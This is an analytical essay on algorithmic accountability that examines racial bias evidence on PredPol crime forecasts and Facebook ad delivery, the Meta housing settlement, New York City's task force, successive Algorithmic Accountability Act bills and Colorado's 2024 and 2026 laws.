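The trial did not measure racial effects. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined them by running PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate independently where drug crime happened, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

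In Lum and Isaac's year-long simulation, PredPol's algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, and used the result in the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew. The 20% is their assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop would work if patrols uncovered more crime, but not that real patrols did so.

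PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company did not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods", according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. His reply comes close to conceding the point about the data. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answers that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer a check on the police records. She argues that records of other crimes are probably skewed too, since neighbourhoods differ in how much crime they report. That is plausible, but the Oakland figures don't show how large the skew is for burglary.

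The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, worked with the website Gizmodo to analyse 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts that the company had accidentally left on an unsecured server. The forecasts covered 38 US cities and counties. In 32 of these places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Some police departments did use the software for drug crime, including the one in Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts. MacDonald responded that the company advised against this but that departments made their own decisions.

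He also said that residents of the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime with which to test this, so it could show who lived in those areas but not whether the forecasts were wrong. It also did not find a feedback loop. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrests in the forecast areas were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one.

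In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that the company's algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not change its product or share the study with its police customers. MacDonald said that the alternative would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

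### Plainfield and the end of PredPol

Testing the forecasts against later crimes is difficult because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. This problem should not arise in Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police paid $20,500 for a year of PredPol but, by their own account, never used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts for the city in 2018 with the crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half of one per cent, matched a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift.

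That figure is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because any single block is unlikely to have a burglary in a given twelve hours, however good the forecast. Even in the Los Angeles trial, where the software did better than the analysts, fewer than one in a hundred of its boxes contained a crime. A better measure is the share of crimes that the forecasts predicted. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) puts this at 34 out of 336, or 10%. The software made about 80 forecasts a day in a small city, and The Markup judges the result only slightly better than picking places at random. Unreported crimes could change these numbers, and Plainfield may not be typical because it ignored its forecasts, but the city got very little for its money.

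I think seismology was mostly not at fault, because the formula combines a steady background rate with a temporary rise, which is a reasonable description of burglary.

In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later, so the aftershock term seems to have had less influence than the long-term hotspots. Lum similarly writes that any reasonable model would have produced much the same forecasts from the Oakland records. Caplan and colleagues are right that earthquake and crime data differ, but they don't explain the most important difference, which is that a seismometer registers a tremor wherever the scientists are, while a crime enters the records only if a victim calls or an officer sees it.

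Nobody had to answer formally for the forecasts. MuckRock reported that after eight years of using PredPol, the Los Angeles police could not measure its effect on crime. The department dropped the software in April 2020, and BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief cited the city's finances, not activists' concerns, as the reason. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023 without announcing any review of its critics' objections. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but says it did not buy the code for predicting crime.

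The courts were little help, because a person whom police stop on a forecast block has no way of knowing about the forecast. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could appeal against the use of his COMPAS score. When The Markup asked the national associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors, neither could recall a trial that began with an arrest resulting from an algorithmic crime prediction.

### Facebook's housing and job adverts

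The primer gives its main example of technological redlining in one sentence, which accurately credits ProPublica with showing that Facebook's advertising system "allowed for discrimination by race and age". In October 2016 ProPublica's reporters bought a housing advert that excluded users with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people, and Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Facebook inferred these affinities from what users did on the site, so the categories were proxies for race.

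Facebook then promised to catch such adverts. In November 2017 the reporters again submitted dozens of adverts for rental housing, set to exclude groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one, nearly all within minutes. The following month, ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that dozens of large employers, including Verizon and Amazon, had limited job adverts on Facebook to younger users. Facebook defended this as accepted industry practice when employers did it responsibly.

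The purchases proved that an advertiser could discriminate and that Facebook's checks failed, but they could not show how many landlords had discriminated or what happened when an advertiser excluded nobody. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) studied the last question by buying job adverts with the same target audience and budget and letting Facebook's software choose who in that audience saw each one. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the adverts were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

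Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina. They targeted Black voters in some areas and white voters in others, inferred viewers' race from their location, and then swapped the areas to check the result. They also made some pictures almost transparent, so that software could detect them but people could not. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was using the picture itself to predict who would respond, before users could react. This problem differs from the one in the primer, and a ban on excluding groups would not solve it, because the advertiser had excluded nobody.

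### Two settlements

Civil rights groups had already sued Facebook over targeting. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, and paid just under $5 million. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting users by age, sex or postcode. The settlement mainly changed the options Facebook offered advertisers, and left its delivery software largely unchanged. Later that year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that seven employers had probably broken the law by keeping job adverts from women, older workers or both.

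The federal housing department also challenged how Facebook delivered adverts. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* records that the housing department had filed a complaint on 13 August 2018, four months after the primer came out. Its investigation led to a lawsuit, which the Justice Department filed and settled on the same day in June 2022. The suit accused Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, of breaking the Fair Housing Act. It alleged both disparate treatment, meaning that Meta deliberately sorted users by traits such as race and sex, and disparate impact, meaning that its algorithms disadvantaged protected groups whatever Meta intended.

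Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. The amount was trivial for the company, and it went to the government, so renters who had missed an advert received none of it. Meta also had to make more substantial changes. It stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and built a Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing adverts.

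The system compares the people who were eligible to see an advert with those who saw it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of those who saw the advert, the variance is 8 points. In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed that by the end of that year the variance should be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's reports every four months, and a court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to hand over. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024.

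This is close to what the primer asked for: a numerical standard, an independent audit and a forum with power over the company. But nearly a fifth of the adverts could miss the target for race. The comparison also starts from the audience the advertiser chose, so a landlord who picks a mostly white area can still reach a mostly white audience. And the system applied to housing, although Ali and colleagues had found their most striking results in job adverts.

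Without any new law on algorithms from Congress, officials applied the Fair Housing Act of 1968 to software much as they would have applied it to a newspaper's property pages. But nearly four years passed between the housing department's complaint and the settlement, and because Meta settled, no judge ruled on whether its delivery algorithm was illegal.

### Disparate impact since 2025

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact liability has since narrowed. In an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review existing court settlements that rely on disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In January 2026 the housing department, which had started the case against Meta, proposed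 deleting its own disparate-impact regulation and leaving the matter to the courts.

The order does not affect claims of disparate treatment, so an agency could still sue a company that deliberately sorts users by race. It matters more for software that never receives a user's race but sorts users along similar lines based on clicks or postcodes. Intent would be very hard to prove in such a case, so disparate impact was the obvious claim to bring. Court oversight of Meta's housing adverts was due to end on 27 June 2026, and any later federal supervision would need a new agreement or a new case.

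An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Private groups can still sue on that basis, if they can afford the kind of testing that Ali and colleagues did. They can also sue under state and local laws. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta under the District of Columbia's laws, alleging that it steers adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts for public universities towards white users. Neither of the earlier settlements covered education adverts. A judge allowed the case to go ahead that July.

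## New York City's task force and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

Data & Society's primer praises one law on algorithms, New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 (introduced as Int 1696-2017). The law required the mayor to set up a task force, which then had 18 months to recommend how the city should manage its own automated decision systems. The task force had to propose ways for residents to get an explanation of a decision, for the city to check whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, sex or age, and for officials to deal with any harm this caused. The law did not regulate any software, and the city did not have to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information.

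Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force's members in May 2018. Eleven months later, Data & Society's director and one of its legal scholars told the city council that they saw little evidence of progress. Haven and Selbst (2019), in *Open Algorithms Law*, urged the city to give the task force immediate access to the systems agencies were using and to the officials who ran them. They argued that fairness depends on the setting, so understanding the trade-offs in scoring defendants before trial teaches someone nothing about assigning children to schools. Without details about specific systems, the task force could only give obvious advice, such as to test systems for bias.

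In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) says it reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Its members could not agree on what counted as an automated decision system, because the law's definition was so broad that a spreadsheet adding up a column might qualify. They recommended a central office to guide the agencies, but disagreed about whether it should have enforcement powers. They left that office to develop a method for deciding whether a system had harmed anyone. According to the report, members sometimes reached agreement by making a recommendation more general.

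Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information and that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* also quotes City Hall's reply that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) complained that the report gave New Yorkers little information about the systems in use. It had joined other groups in publishing a rival account, AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019). In Bovens's terms, the task force was a forum that could question the agencies but could not make them answer.

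### The briefing and the federal bill

On 10 April 2019, a year after the primer came out, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The clearest link to the primer is Mutale Nkonde, a fellow at Data & Society who also advised Clarke on technology policy. Nkonde led the 2018 congressional briefing, according to Data & Society's annual report. According to her witness biography for a later congressional hearing, she told Clarke about racial bias in software for sorting CVs, deciding bail and recognising faces, and began working with Clarke's team to draft the bill.

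This is good evidence that someone closely involved in the briefing helped shape the bill, but much weaker evidence that the primer did. Nkonde was not one of its four authors, and she could have raised the same concerns without it. The annual report lists the bill right after the briefing but does not claim that the briefing led to it. Nine days after the bill appeared, researchers at the institute welcomed it in Data & Society's *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019). They noted that Nkonde had been among those who briefed Clarke about it, but did not mention the primer. The institute would have had good reason to mention the primer if the drafters had relied on it.

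The bill also had other influences. Wyden (2019), introducing it in the Senate, credited "a flood of news reports and investigations" with bringing the problem to light. *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, traces part of the bill to European and Californian privacy law. The bill called for "data protection impact assessments", a term from the European Union's data protection regulation. American environmental law has required impact assessments for longer, since 1970. The phrase "algorithmic accountability" in the titles of both the primer and the bill is weak evidence of a link, since Data & Society had already published a paper on the subject under that name in 2014 and New and Castro used the phrase in 2018.

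Most likely, the briefing helped inform Clarke's office about a problem journalists had already made prominent, and the drafters took their main tool from privacy and environmental law.

### What the 2019 bill required

The bill covered companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue, or with data about a million consumers or devices, had to assess any "high-risk" system they used. A system could be high-risk if it might produce biased decisions or endanger privacy, used data on sensitive matters such as health or work performance to make important decisions, involved personal data such as race or religion, or monitored a large public place.

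For each system, new or already in use, the company would have to describe the design, training data and purpose, and assess the benefits, the costs and the risks to fairness, accuracy, privacy and security. It would also have to consult outsiders where "reasonably possible" and "reasonably address" the problems it found. The FTC would write the detailed regulations and could treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice.

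This bill would have required a large employer to study whether its hiring software treated women unfairly. But the employer could have kept the study secret, so a rejected applicant would probably never have learned the results. Congress took no further action. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a page that tracked the House bill, lists the last major action as 11 April, the day after the bill was introduced.

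### The versions of 2022, 2023 and 2025

The sponsors consulted dozens of experts and advocacy groups and introduced a revised bill in February 2022. According to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2022), it clarified which companies and algorithms were covered and gave more detail on what companies would have to report. It would also add 75 staff to the FTC and create a public repository of information about the systems.

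The sponsors tried again in 2023 and 2025. The Senate bill in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) has the same official title as its 2025 successor, which refers to impact assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes". The second term means any process that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. The 2025 House bill instead refers to "covered algorithms", but a summary by Congress.wiki (2025) describes much the same duties.

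The Senate text, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), defines coverage by the kind of decision instead of the kind of data. It lists critical decisions about education, employment, utilities, family planning, finance, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC may add others with comparable effects. A company that uses a system for these decisions is covered if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, has more than $250 million in equity value, or uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices for such systems. A vendor is covered if it has $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value and expects a company that meets one of those thresholds to use its product for a critical decision.

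The company must assess its system both before and after putting it to use. Among other things, it has to:

- describe the process that the system replaces and that process's known failings;
- test whether the system performs differently by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits, where it has the data;
- document where the training data came from and how representative they are;
- record any likely harm that it chose not to fix, and its reasons.

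A company sends the FTC a summary before launch and another every year, but can keep the full assessment to itself. The public gets less information than the FTC. The repository must name the company and the decision, link to any way of appealing and, where possible, give the data sources and the types of metric used, but it does not have to include the results. A jobseeker could therefore learn that an employer had measured its software's accuracy, but not how accurate it was or whether it was less accurate for women.

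The FTC would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies might not have to comply until January 2031, and the repository might not open until that summer.

### How the 2025 bill compares with the primer

The bill is closest to the primer in its treatment of responsibility. Caplan and colleagues wanted attention kept on the people who make algorithms, and the bill requires both the vendor and the user of a system to assess it, a duty that no private contract can remove. This would make it harder for an employer and a vendor to each send a complaint to the other. But the duty covers only assessment, and the bill does not say who must answer for a particular wrong decision.

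The bill adopts the idea of testing before and after release but lets companies test their own products. It mentions independent auditing only as one example of how a company might consult others, and it requires consultation only "to the extent possible". Caplan and colleagues had wanted a permanent structure for independent audits.

The assessments would be more standardised than anything that existed in 2018, since the FTC would set the format of the summaries and publish templates. But the bill would have each company describe "what is deemed successful performance" and sets no limit on racial disparities. A vendor in Northpointe's position could still choose equal predictive value as its measure of fairness. It would have to report differences in performance, which is an improvement, but the FTC could not tell from the bill whether error rates as unequal as those in Broward County were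 acceptable.

The bill is weakest on redress. It would require companies to assess whether people can contest or correct a decision, but not to offer a way to do so. Companies would also have to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely serious harm, which may help future applicants more than those already rejected. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents and seek "appropriate relief", possibly including compensation, but rejected applicants would have no right to sue under the bill.

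### Would the bill cover COMPAS?

When Wyden introduced the first bill, he said that algorithms could determine whether Americans were "even sent to jail". Clarke made a similar point about prison in 2022. But the FTC has no jurisdiction over courts, sheriffs or police departments, so the bill could apply to COMPAS only through the company that sells it.

Maréchal (2022), in *Lawmakers are talking the talk on Big Tech accountability*, calls the bill's omission of government agencies a big drawback but says the bill would still cover tools that private companies develop for them. The 2025 text does not support this for a vendor that sells only to courts. The $5 million rule applies to a vendor that expects a large company under the FTC's jurisdiction to use its product, and a court is not such a company. A big vendor might instead come under the rule for users, because the bill counts selling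 as deployment, but only if it sells a "process" for making critical decisions.

Even then, the list of critical decisions does not include bail or sentencing. It includes "legal services", but that seems to mean services such as arbitration. The FTC could add another "service, program, or opportunity", which might include a place on a treatment programme but does not naturally describe a jail sentence. The law would therefore probably not cover COMPAS, or crime forecasts that a company sold only to the police. Facebook's advertising system is more likely to be covered, because the FTC could decide that choosing who sees a job advert affects access to employment.

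### Criticisms of the bill

Selbst, who had testified in New York, and Margot Kaminski, another legal scholar, criticised the 2019 bill in *The New York Times* for its weak accountability to the public. Under the bill, a company would examine itself, consult outsiders when it found this reasonable, and publish nothing. The repository added in 2022 partly addresses this concern, since advocates could find out which companies automate which decisions. But without the results of a company's assessment, they would still struggle to challenge its account of its own system.

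Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, who was on the other side of the debate, partly shared this complaint. His *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) argued that companies should publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, so that groups such as Consumer Reports could explain them to the public.

New's main objection was that the bill singled out algorithms. He argued that if a decision could seriously harm someone, it should not matter whether a person or a program made it, and that a stricter rule for programs would discourage companies from using them even when they were better. This is a fair warning, and the 2025 text partly addresses it by making companies examine the process that a new system replaces. Still, one reason to treat software differently is that a popular hiring program can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of firms, while a biased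 recruiter affects only the applicants that recruiter sees. Discrimination law already applies to human decisions too, so the bill would add a duty to look for a problem that is hard to see from outside.

Some of his other objections apply less to the 2025 bill. He complained that a clothing retailer would have to assess a large database just because it recorded customers' gender, but the bill now covers a system only if it informs a critical decision. He also thought it unworkable to assess every minor software update. The bill now calls for ongoing assessment with yearly summaries, and directs the FTC to write guidelines on which systems a company should assess first. The exemption for smaller firms remains, although the lower threshold for vendors narrows it.

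New would have preferred voluntary assessments. The FTC would presume that a company that met its guidelines meant no harm, and perhaps give it 30 or 60 days to fix a fault before acting. This would reward careful companies but do little about an employer that never does an assessment, because the FTC would first need evidence of harm from another source.

The researchers at Data & Society worried about how companies would use the freedom the bill gave them. They cited the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that companies often reduce flexible rules to a "meaningless checklist" when they decide for themselves how to comply. The 2025 text leaves plenty of room for this, because a company must do most things only "to the extent possible" and may record that a requirement was infeasible, for instance because it had no data on race.

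They nevertheless defended impact assessments. Supporters of environmental impact assessments say they make managers consider risks earlier, so even a company that changes a project to avoid an assessment may have done what the law intended. The researchers also thought it sensible for Congress to set a baseline and leave the details to the FTC, as it had done with environmental regulators, and they wanted social scientists to study how engineers work before the agency wrote its rules. But the public can read environmental impact statements, and opponents can challenge a project in court over them. The bill gives outsiders neither the full assessment nor a right to sue, so the FTC, with 75 extra staff, would have to detect careless assessments on its own.

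### The bill in Congress

On 1 March 2022 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the 2022 version and four other technology bills. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists Nkonde, who by then ran AI for the People, among the four witnesses. According to Maréchal, Republicans directed most of their questions to a Florida police official and asked about online crime. She expected at least some of the Democrats' bills to get out of committee. Congress did not pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it the following year.

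Neither current version of the bill had received a hearing or left committee by late summer 2026. Wyden introduced S. 2164 on 25 June 2025, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee the same day. Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 on 19 September 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Nkonde's organisation endorsed the House bill (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025). LegiScan lists eight sponsors for the Senate bill (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025) and 31 for the House bill, all Democrats. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

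### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that was closer to the federal bill, with duties to manage risks and carry out impact assessments. It never took effect. Businesses objected to its breadth, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). According to CFO Dive, the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

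The new law requires much less self-examination than the federal bill but gives people more rights. From 1 January 2027, an employer must tell applicants when software will materially influence a hiring decision. If an applicant is rejected, the employer must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that applicants cannot demand a correction of the score itself. The law also covers housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, and it applies to companies of any size and to non-profit organisations.

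Vendors must give their customers documentation of a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Like the federal bill, the law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it specifies how courts should divide fault between vendor and user when someone sues under existing discrimination law.

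The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for a delay of at least a year after the state publishes its final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the October draft keeps the January date and assures businesses only that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". That assurance may weaken the law in its first months. Even with full enforcement, a rejected applicant in Colorado could make the employer review her case again, but the law would not require anyone to test whether the software rejects women more often than men.
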